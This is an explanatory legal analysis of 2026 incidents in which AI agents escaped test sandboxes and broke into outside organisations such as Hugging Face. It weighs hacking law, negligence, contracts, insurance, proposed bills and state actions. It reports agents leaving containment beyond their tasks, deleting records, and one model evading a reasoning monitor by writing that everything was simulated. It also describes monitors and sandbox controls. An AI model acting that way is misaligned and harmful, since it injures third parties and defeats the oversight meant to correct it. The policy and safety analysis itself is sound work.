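OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July and removed the shared package server from the environment where its agents run. High-risk agents must now work inside virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, so that a single flaw should not let them out. OpenAI also uses software to monitor the agents' reasoning and actions. If it raises a severe alarm, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

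Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and added a filter that blocks attempts to probe or leave the test environment before they run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also sets out rules for outside testers who use its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards. Testers should check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution. Prompts must specify the allowed targets and should give limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than statements of fact. If somebody has left a connection open, an order still applies, but a statement that the model has no internet access is false and gives it a reason to think that the real internet is fake.

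AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is introducing monitors that can block an action during a run. Irregular still says that fully testing models' abilities requires internet access, which means accepting some risk to outsiders.

Monitoring software can also fail. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, using records from the company's three main incidents. It missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model had written persuasively that everything was simulated. A different monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, caught the behaviour.

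These cases make sandboxes a less convincing guarantee of safety. The Anthropic and Meta incidents are easier to prevent, because the test environments were not isolated and a proper network check would have found the open connection. OpenAI's case is harder because its sandbox did block direct internet access, but the agents needed a service outside it and were assigned to find and exploit software flaws. As models get better at this, they also get better at finding flaws in whatever separates them from the internet. Engineers can reduce the number of connections, but an agent in a sandbox usually has to communicate with a model running elsewhere, so even Anthropic's strict default for outside testers leaves one connection open.

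## Can a company be prosecuted or sued under hacking law for what its agent did?

Prosecutors can charge a company that orders its agent to break into a stranger's computer, much as they could if an employee had typed the commands. The incidents of 2026 are harder cases because nobody at the companies told the agents to attack those outside organisations. The CFAA punishes people who intentionally access computers without permission, and someone who takes a foolish risk with an agent does not necessarily intend a break-in. A victim who sues under the Act has the same difficulty, because they must also prove a violation.

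### What the defendant must have intended

Berris (2020) lists seven kinds of offence under the Act in a guide written for Congress. The two that best fit a stray agent are obtaining information, in paragraph (a)(2), and causing damage, in paragraph (a)(5). The damage paragraph has three clauses, which differ mainly in the state of mind they require.

| Clause | State of mind about getting in | State of mind about damage | Usual maximum for a first offence |
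|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentional | No damage needed | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
| (a)(5)(A) | No access needed, but the person must knowingly send a program or command | Intentional | 10 years |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentional | Reckless | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentional | None required, but damage and loss must follow | 1 year |

The maximums for clauses (A) and (B) apply only if the attack has a serious result, such as losses of at least $5,000 or damage to ten or more computers within a year.

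Recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway without a good reason. Suppose an intruder breaks into Larkfield's server and runs a command that wipes the customer table. Clause (A) applies if the intruder wanted to wipe it, clause (B) if they knew the command might wipe it and ran it anyway, and clause (C) if they had no idea. In the official text on GovInfo, clauses (B) and (C) both require intentional access, so someone who never meant to get into anybody's computer commits neither offence, however careless they were.

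The distinction between intending access and intending damage goes back to Robert Tappan Morris, whose worm clogged the early internet in 1988. A jury convicted Morris under an earlier version of the damage offence, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, Morris argued that the government should have had to prove he intended the harm as well as the access. The Second Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Morris* (1991), ruling that his intent to enter other people's machines met the intent requirement. Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his permission, since he had accounts at several universities. The court rejected this too, because he had built the worm to get into machines where he had no account.

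In *United States v. Sablan* (1996), the Ninth Circuit also refused to extend the intent requirement to damage. This federal appeals court covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters. But Kerr, a law professor who cites the case in the *New York University Law Review*, points out that most laws against unauthorised access require the defendant to know both that they are accessing a computer and that they lack permission.

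According to the Morris opinion, Congress replaced the word "knowingly" in the access offence with "intentionally" in 1986 so that the law would not catch people who got into someone else's files through a mistake or carelessness. An AI company whose agent escaped from a badly built sandbox would use this history to argue that it belongs in that group.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

An intentional break-in requires a person who accessed the system, and when an agent is involved, it may be unclear who that was. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to consider the question, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The case concerned shopping rather than security testing. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can buy things for the user. Amazon told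 Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store, tried to block it, and sued in November 2025.

In March 2026 a trial judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued. The judge thought Amazon would probably win because it had refused the assistant permission, even though customers had let the assistant into their accounts. Legal commentary from July treats this order as an early sign that courts would apply the CFAA to agents' developers. The Ninth Circuit then vacated the order.

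The appeals judges examined how the assistant works. When a user asks it to find a product, it takes screenshots of the page in the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for moving around the site. The user's browser carries out those instructions, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, traces the clearest version of this description to a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and several other organisations.

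The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read that word to mean a person. The assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to the opinion quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). Following *Van Buren*, the judges understood access as entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity had received pictures and sent instructions, but it was the user who had entered Amazon's system. Amazon's claim under California's hacking law failed for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly.

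The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary people who used the assistant into criminals. They had to distinguish the case from *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the same court had held a company liable under the CFAA for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the earlier judges focused on whether Power Ventures had permission and assumed that it had accessed Facebook's computers.

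On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). But the ruling is narrow, and the judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists questions they left open, including whether Perplexity had permission, whether Amazon had lost enough money to sue, and whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. The judges also did not decide whether a developer with more control over its agent would count as accessing a site. The case has gone back to the trial court, where fuller evidence could change the result.

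OpenAI would have difficulty using Perplexity's defence. Comet's users chose the task, and their own computers contacted Amazon. OpenAI built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and no outside user was involved. If the agents were only a tool, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for the tool's user. The ruling may therefore make it easier to argue that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers, but it doesn't help prove that OpenAI did so intentionally.

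Security companies that run testing agents from their own servers should be cautious too. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that direct contact between the developer's servers and the target could change the result. If such an agent strays from Larkfield's checkout to the payment firm's computers, a court might not treat Larkfield as the only one accessing them.

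### Switching off the safeguards

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, argue that a company could be liable under clause (B) even if no one told the agent to break in. Their example is a company that assigns a very capable model to exploit software, deliberately disables its safeguards, and leaves it some connection to the internet. OpenAI's tests closely match this example. Disabling the safeguards is also reasonable evidence of recklessness about damage, since the company presumably knows why they were there.

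But clause (B) still requires intentional access, and a company does not access anyone's computer by disabling a safeguard. At most, disabling it shows that the company knowingly risked a break-in. That would be recklessness about access, which paragraph (a)(5) does not punish.

The court decisions that Cohen and colleagues cite do not solve this problem. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court in Georgia found that a car owner had adequately alleged intent after a remote software update caused damage. Porsche may not have wanted the damage, but it meant to send the update into the car, just as Morris meant his worm to enter other people's machines. OpenAI, by contrast, meant its agents to attack test targets that it had the right to attack.

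The doctrine of transferred intent would not help a prosecutor, because OpenAI's plan to attack its own targets was lawful, so there was no guilty intent to transfer to Hugging Face. Under that doctrine, someone who shoots at one person and kills another is still guilty of murder, because the shooter already had a criminal purpose.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling, which came the day after the alert, probably weakens the Ballard Spahr argument further. The judges refused to extend the Act to a new technology and resolved doubts in the defendant's favour. Their approach would make it hard to treat a decision about safeguards as an intentional break-in.

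Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons for removing a safeguard, the containment they relied on, and who approved the decision. A careful record could help rebut a charge of recklessness. But a record showing that staff predicted the break-in and went ahead with weak containment would be strong evidence for the prosecution.

### Three cases and wilful blindness

*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, describes three situations in which a prosecutor might try to use the CFAA: an agent's user orders a break-in, gives a vague instruction that leads to one, or loses control of an agent that has a legitimate task. The firm also expects prosecutors to rely on wilful blindness, the rule that someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact can be treated as knowing it.

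The Supreme Court explained this rule in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling the lawyer about the copying. The Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if it believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately acts to avoid learning it, so recklessness isn't enough. Wilful blindness substitutes for knowledge, but the CFAA requires intentional access. Wilful blindness might prove that a defendant knew it lacked permission, but a court could reasonably refuse to accept it as proof that the defendant intended to gain access.

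If a rival garden shop tells an agent to break into Larkfield's database and copy the customer list, the rival clearly intends the access, even though the agent chooses the exploit. Morris did not choose each machine his worm entered either. Prosecutors would not need to rely on wilful blindness. The agent's developer would have a stronger defence than the rival, especially if the agent ran on the rival's own computer. But a developer who knowingly helped could still be charged as a participant.

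The case is much less clear if the rival says only, "Find out what Larkfield pays its suppliers." The agent might search public records, or it might break into Larkfield's accounts. Alston & Bird think the result could depend on whether the break-in was foreseeable enough to show knowledge or intent. This seems too generous to the prosecution, because careless people also cause foreseeable harm. The rival also differs from Morris, who designed his program to break in, because an agent could carry out this instruction lawfully.

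Wilful blindness would be more useful to the prosecutor here. If the rival's owner had seen the agent steal passwords on an earlier job, then gave it a similar instruction and had staff delete the logs unread, a jury could infer that the owner expected another break-in and wanted to be able to deny knowing about it. The jury might even conclude that the owner wanted the break-in. The charge would be much weaker if the owner had no such warning and kept the logs.

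In the remaining situation, Larkfield hires a testing firm, and the firm's agent moves from the shop's website into the payment company's computers. Unlike Morris, the firm intended to attack only machines it had permission to attack. Alston & Bird consider this the hardest case to prosecute, unless the firm had ignored earlier warnings, disabled safety controls or knowingly given the agent excessive permissions. Wilful blindness could apply if the firm strongly suspected that its agent was leaving the scope and switched off the alerts to avoid finding out.

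The firm's position would change as soon as an employee saw the agent inside the payment company and let it continue, because the firm would then know that the access was unauthorised and be choosing to continue it.

OpenAI's case is closest to the test that got out of control. The most awkward fact for the company is that staff had noticed an agent going online without permission and later let a suspicious run continue. But knowing that an agent has reached the internet is different from knowing that it is breaking into another company, and OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until the attack was over.

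The next company to have such an accident may find it harder to say it did not know the risk. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company could say it did not know an agent might act this way. AISI's results support this, since Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one in five runs. If the runs were independent, ten of them would have had a roughly 90% chance of including at least one such action. Many of the actions were not break-ins, but a company that repeated the experiment would know it was taking a serious risk.

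This knowledge makes recklessness easier to prove, and it might satisfy the "high probability" part of wilful blindness. But wilful blindness also requires that the company avoided learning the truth, and a company that watches its agents closely is doing the opposite. Being nearly certain that one run in a large batch will go wrong is not quite the same as wanting it to, so a court would have to decide whether it is close enough to count as intent.

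### If the agent were an employee

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate on 30 September 2026 that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the OpenAI incident would produce something like a criminal indictment that included a confession.

American courts generally hold a company criminally responsible for what an employee does within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This rule relies on the employee being a person who can form a criminal intent, which the law then attributes to the employer. Some agents had written that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. If an employee had written that, it would be strong evidence against the employee. But the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's assistant as a tool, and no established rule treats a model's written reasoning as its owner's state of mind, so prosecutors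 would still need to find a human with the required intent.

Ohm told senators that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws in some cases, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which would make them responsible for harm without proof of fault.

Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, is more doubtful about the present law. He told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" for these incidents. He was also unsure that an amendment would help, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to apply equally to every technology. Bailey helped develop the department's policy on good-faith research, so his view is a useful guide to how a federal prosecutor might think, though it doesn't bind current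 officials.

The main obstacle to a prosecution is that no human decided to break in. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes a general consensus that a CFAA violation is doubtful, mainly for this reason. Its writer, Mike Masnick, adds that the incidents did little real damage compared with the Morris worm. That argument is weaker, because paragraph (a)(2) doesn't require damage and Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records at one of the companies it attacked.

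### Suing under the Act

Section 1030(g) allows anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation to sue the violator for compensation or a court order. The plaintiff must prove every element of the violation, but only has to show that each is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims could sue on the basis of recklessness or foreseeability. But a foreseeable break-in is not a violation unless the defendant also had the state of mind that the offence requires.

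The plaintiff must also show one of five results. The most common is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which can include the cost of investigating the attack and restoring the system. Hugging Face had to reconstruct thousands of automated actions, so its loss would probably be well above $5,000. The other results are interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to a government computer used for justice, defence or national security. If an agent altered treatment records at a dental practice, the practice might therefore be able to sue over a loss below $5,000.

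A plaintiff who relies only on the $5,000 rule can recover only economic damages. Victims must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage, so Hugging Face has until about July 2028.

The last sentence of section 1030(g) bars suits under the Act for the negligent design or manufacture of software. A victim therefore can't avoid the problem of intent by arguing that an AI developer trained its model carelessly. That claim would have to be brought under ordinary negligence law.

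### The British test

British law leaves a similar gap. Recklessness about the harm is enough for the damage offences in the Computer Misuse Act 1990, but the person must also know that the act is unauthorised. Switching off safeguards might therefore prove that a company was reckless about the harm, but not that it knew its agent would attack a stranger.

Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies this as a possible gap in the law. The London law firm asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm to computers.

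The British impairment offence makes it easier to connect a company with its agent's actions. It covers causing any unauthorised act, not only access, so a court could find that a company had caused the agent's commands without first deciding who entered the target computer. The court would still have to decide what the company knew. Victims cannot sue under the Computer Misuse Act, so they would need to use another area of law.

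### Charges, an executive order and new bills

By early December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have charged an AI company over that year's incidents, and no victim appears to have sued one under the CFAA. Hugging Face reported its break-in to law enforcement in July, according to Lawfare. The lawyers Johnson interviewed for an article published on 2 October were still discussing charges as a hypothetical. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a case, so they may not have ruled out charges. TechCrunch, quoted by Techdirt, suggested that the Justice Department might be keener to prosecute if an agent had damaged critical infrastructure or come from a Chinese company.

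Section 4 of Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. It specifically mentions "employing AI agents" to get data unlawfully for a later crime. Alston & Bird point out that the order does not expand the CFAA or give victims a new right to sue. Its wording also fits a criminal who uses an agent better than a company that loses control of one.

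Only Congress can change the offence itself. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that it may need to, because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make both developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

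When Hawley announced the plan, he proposed making AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, Roll Call reports. The bill would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies or users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Under the proposed liability tests, Larkfield's testing firm would be the more likely defendant if it sent a well-designed agent onto the internet without any limits. The agent's developer would be the more likely defendant if the firm set proper limits but the developer had ignored a dangerous flaw. OpenAI was both developer and user in the Hugging Face incident, so both tests could apply to it.

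These tests would make the Ballard Spahr argument much stronger. A court could ask whether it was reckless to run a capable model without safeguards, and would not have to find that anyone intended the break-in. The bill had reached the Senate by 1 October, but it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Trump and many Republicans oppose heavier regulation because they want American companies to stay ahead of China.

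Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, describes three other bills aimed more at prevention. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give NIST a year to write standards for deploying agents securely, including tamper-proof logs of the agents' actions. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though federal contractors would be under pressure to meet them. Senator Mark Warner's bill would create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. As Sabin describes them, none of the bills would change the intent prosecutors must prove under the CFAA.

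## Who pays for the damage?

The company that set the agent running will usually face the first claim, because it chose the agent's target, tools and controls. A victim who sues for negligence doesn't have to prove that anybody intended a break-in, and proving that is the main obstacle under the CFAA. But courts often refuse to compensate a business for negligence if it has lost only money. If a court does award damages, contracts and insurance determine who ultimately pays them.

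Suppose Larkfield hires a testing firm to attack its web server. The firm's agent runs on a language model rented from another company. On the server, the agent finds a password for the ordering system of the shop's seed wholesaler. The wholesaler is outside the test's scope and hasn't agreed to be tested, but the agent logs in, and its next exploit crashes the system. The wholesaler spends $60,000 on repairs and loses $340,000 in profit during the three days it can't take orders.

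### The possible defendants

The wholesaler could sue the testing firm, the model company, Larkfield, or all three. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains that the defendants could also bring claims against each other, much as a shop that sells a faulty product may sue the manufacturer.

| Defendant | What the wholesaler would try to prove | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Testing firm | A careful tester would have kept the agent within its scope | Nobody could have predicted what the agent did |
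| Model company | The model was unsafe, or the company failed to warn its customers about it | The testing firm chose the tools and controls |
| Larkfield | It looked after the password badly or gave the firm a careless brief | It relied on specialists |

A court might also reduce the award if the wholesaler's own security was poor, for example because it had given a customer's account administrator powers.

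### What negligence requires

To win a negligence claim, the wholesaler must prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care and broke that duty, and that this caused a loss of a kind the law compensates. Under the general duty in California's Civil Code, people must answer for injuries that result from a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis written for state lawmakers.

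American courts sometimes decide whether a defendant should have taken a precaution by comparing its cost with the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. If *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it and *L* the resulting loss, leaving it out is negligent when:

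*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose the testing firm could have spent $1,000 on a filter that blocks traffic to unlisted addresses. The filter would have cut the chance of a test causing a stranger a $400,000 loss from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, reducing the expected loss per test from $4,000 to $400. The firm was negligent to leave it out because $1,000 would have prevented $3,600 of expected loss.

These figures are invented. Nobody publishes accident rates for agents, so a real court would rely heavily on what other careful testers do. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that negligence will be hard to prove while norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging. Anat Lior of Drexel University is more optimistic. She points out that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the circumstances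 without examining the car's software. A court might reason the same way about an agent found inside a company that nobody had listed as a target.

The testing firm will probably argue that it could not have foreseen the agent's behaviour. But the wholesaler generally needs to show only that this type of harm was foreseeable, not that the exact password or exploit was. Mishcon de Reya points out that this is easier to show after the Hugging Face attack.

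The kind of loss may be a bigger obstacle to the wholesaler's claim than foreseeability. Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. Courts in many countries restrict claims for it because one careless act can cost many people money. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen cut the power cable to a steel factory. The court compensated the factory for the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not for the further batches it could have melted during the power cut. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court similarly rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost customers after a gas leak drove residents away.

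The wholesaler's missed orders look a lot like those further batches. The wholesaler's best argument would be that the agent corrupted its database, so the lost profit followed from damage to property. But courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property for this purpose. The claim would be weaker if the agent only overloaded a server that worked again after a restart.

The wholesaler may have a simpler claim against Larkfield, because the two have a supply contract. If Larkfield promised in that contract to keep the password secure, the wholesaler could sue for breach of contract, and the restriction on pure economic loss would not apply.

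### Tool or employee?

Under vicarious liability, an employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If this rule covered software, the wholesaler could concentrate on the agent's conduct and would not have to find a mistake in how the firm set it up.

But vicarious liability depends on a person having done something wrong, and a program is not a legal person. Nor is it a legal "agent", because, as the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz explains, an agent must consent to act for someone else and under that person's control, and a program can't consent. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) compare AI systems to animals. The law treats both as property, so the victim sues the owner.

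The testing firm can still be vicariously liable for its employees' mistakes, such as loading the wrong list of targets. Larkfield usually won't be liable for the firm's mistakes, because the firm is an independent contractor, but it would be liable for its own carelessness in choosing or briefing the firm. A software company can also be a legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers who used its screening software.

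The legal scholar Ahmed Ghappour regards the model as the company's tool, which fits the Ninth Circuit's description of Perplexity's assistant. On this view, a company can't blame its model as it might a disobedient employee, but it is generally liable for an accident only if it was negligent. Similarly, someone whose car skids into a fence generally owes compensation only if they drove or maintained it carelessly. Treating the model as an employee would make the company liable more often.

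Mukherjee and Chang propose using evidence of how the agent operated to trace responsibility to people. A court would examine the agent's goals, predictions and safety controls in place of evidence of intent, foresight and care. In the wholesaler's case, the log might show that the agent had identified the ordering system as someone else's and that nothing in its set-up made it stop. This would be useful evidence against whoever designed the set-up, and the court would not need to decide whether the agent had a mind.

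### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026). The law would stop the model company and the testing firm, and perhaps Larkfield, from using that argument in a Californian court.

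The law changes less than it might appear to, since the Senate committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument. Its one example of an attempt was Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly promised a passenger a discount. The airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

AB 316 also leaves the claimant to prove everything else. The final text lets defendants argue about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault, although business groups had worried that the bill would bar any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The testing firm can't use the agent's autonomy as a defence, but it can argue that it had no way of knowing what the agent would do. The same evidence could support both arguments, so judges will have to decide when an argument about foreseeability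 amounts to the forbidden defence.

A lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack may test the law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST relies on AB 316 and California's computer crime law, and that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

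Even with AB 316, the main difficulty for LASST is that the computer crime claim requires OpenAI to have acted "knowingly". LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. AB 316 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so LASST may have to explain how an attack on Hugging Face harmed LASST.

### Product liability and the European directive

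The wholesaler might argue that the agent, or the model inside it, was a defective product. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz suggest that a claimant could object to missing guardrails, the lack of human approval for high-stakes actions, or a failure to warn customers about the risks. Courts would probably ask whether a safer design was feasible. But American courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. Product liability, like negligence, also offers little to a business whose loss is purely financial.

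The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective software in products first supplied or put into service after 8 December 2026. Its preamble includes software that customers use over the internet and treats AI providers as manufacturers. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. A manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

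The wholesaler can't claim under the directive, which compensates only human beings. The directive also excludes pure economic loss and property used exclusively for work. It excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses the data privately, so a wholesaler who traded as an individual still could not claim for a ruined order database. If the agent had spread to an employee's home computer and destroyed family photographs, the employee could claim the cost of recovering them.

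The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and this exclusion would cover many agents that academics publish. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. OpenAI's unreleased research model might have fallen outside the directive for that reason, even if the rules had already applied in July 2026.

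### Should the developer pay without fault?

Paul Ohm wants Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which would make them pay for damage even if they had been careful. American courts already apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

A testing firm that installs the invented filter still causes an average of $400 in harm per test. Under negligence law, the firm has been careful, so strangers bear that loss. Strict liability would make the firm pay, which would give it a reason to refuse any test that isn't worth the extra $400. Victims also wouldn't have to find a mistake in someone else's system, which is difficult. The rule seems fair to the wholesaler too, since it gained nothing from the test and had no chance to refuse it.

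Calo doubts that courts would impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. The rule for dangerous activities also applies mainly to physical harm, so it fits a claim over a burst pipeline better than one over missed seed orders.

Deciding who should pay is also difficult. Lior thinks the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy the model should bear a share if their choices contributed to the harm. But if the laboratory had to pay for every accident, it might stop serving security testers, even careful ones. The public also benefits when a tester finds a flaw before a criminal does, so a testing firm that pays for all the harm it causes but earns only its fee might do too little testing.

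Strict liability is therefore easiest to defend for harm to strangers like the wholesaler, whereas Larkfield and its testing firm can negotiate with each other over who bears the risk.

### Moving the loss by contract

Companies shift losses through indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's costs, and through caps on what one party can claim from another. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expect many early disputes over agents to arise between businesses and their AI suppliers. A business can ask for an indemnity against the agent's unauthorised actions, while the supplier can disclaim responsibility, limit damages, or make human supervision a condition of the deal.

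Suppose the wholesaler wins $400,000 from the testing firm, and the firm's contract with the model company caps claims at one year's fees, which were $20,000. Even if the model was to blame, the firm would bear at least $380,000. If the contract required a person to watch every run and nobody did, the firm might recover nothing. The firm may also have persuaded Larkfield, the shop that bought the test, to indemnify it against claims by outsiders. Larkfield could then end up paying for the damage.

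These contracts don't bind the wholesaler, which never signed them, but they still affect its chances of being paid. If a small testing firm has promised not to pursue a rich model company and then goes bankrupt, the wholesaler may win its case against the firm and collect very little. It could sue the model company directly, but it would have to prove that the company was negligent or that the model was defective.

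### What insurance covers

The wholesaler may get money fastest from its own insurer. A cyber policy typically pays for repairs and lost income after an attack, subject to limits and a waiting period. The policyholder typically doesn't have to prove who was at fault. The insurer can then take over the claim against the testing firm.

The testing firm would rely on professional liability insurance, which covers claims that its services were negligent. General liability insurance would help less, because standard American policies cover bodily injury and damage to physical property, and usually exclude damage to data.

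Insurers differ on whether to cover claims involving AI. In 2024 Coalition, an American cyber insurer, added wording that counts a security failure caused by AI as an insured event. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, another American insurer, drafted wording for professional and management liability policies that excludes claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard forms for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

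Coalition's wording would help a victim whose policy included it. A testing firm with Berkley's exclusion would have no cover for the most obvious risk in its business. If a firm's policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer might still argue that breaking into a stranger's network was an unlawful act rather than a professional mistake. The firm would then need to show that nobody at the firm had intended the break-in, and a log showing that an employee watched it happen would badly weaken its case.

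### Hugging Face and the regulators

A lawsuit by Hugging Face might have let a court answer some of these questions, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he had no plans to sue OpenAI, the Independent Tribune reports. He also said he feared attacks by agents whose creators are not accountable for them. Other victims may decide to sue. By 30 September OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

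Governments have been more active than victims. On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told the company to preserve its records and asked it to stop evaluations that push models towards advanced attacks until it showed that it could run them safely.

Alabama opened its own investigation and announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) demands evidence of all the harm that anyone suffered, a description of OpenAI's safety measures, and the names of staff who raised concerns about testing. A victim suing for negligence would want the same information, though it may never become public.

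On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about security incidents and safeguards. Axios reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and also covered marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. That power would apply more clearly to an AI company that misled its customers about how safely it tests its models than to an attack on another company.

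California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses the company of using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. California also alleges that agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*) and that OpenAI stonewalled the state's investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has yet tested these allegations.

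The case relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, so the state can win without proving that OpenAI committed a hacking offence. But civil penalties go to public funds, and a victory would not by itself repay Hugging Face for its investigation. The case could still help later claimants if the evidence shows what OpenAI's staff knew and which precautions they rejected.

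### Uncertain costs and known ones

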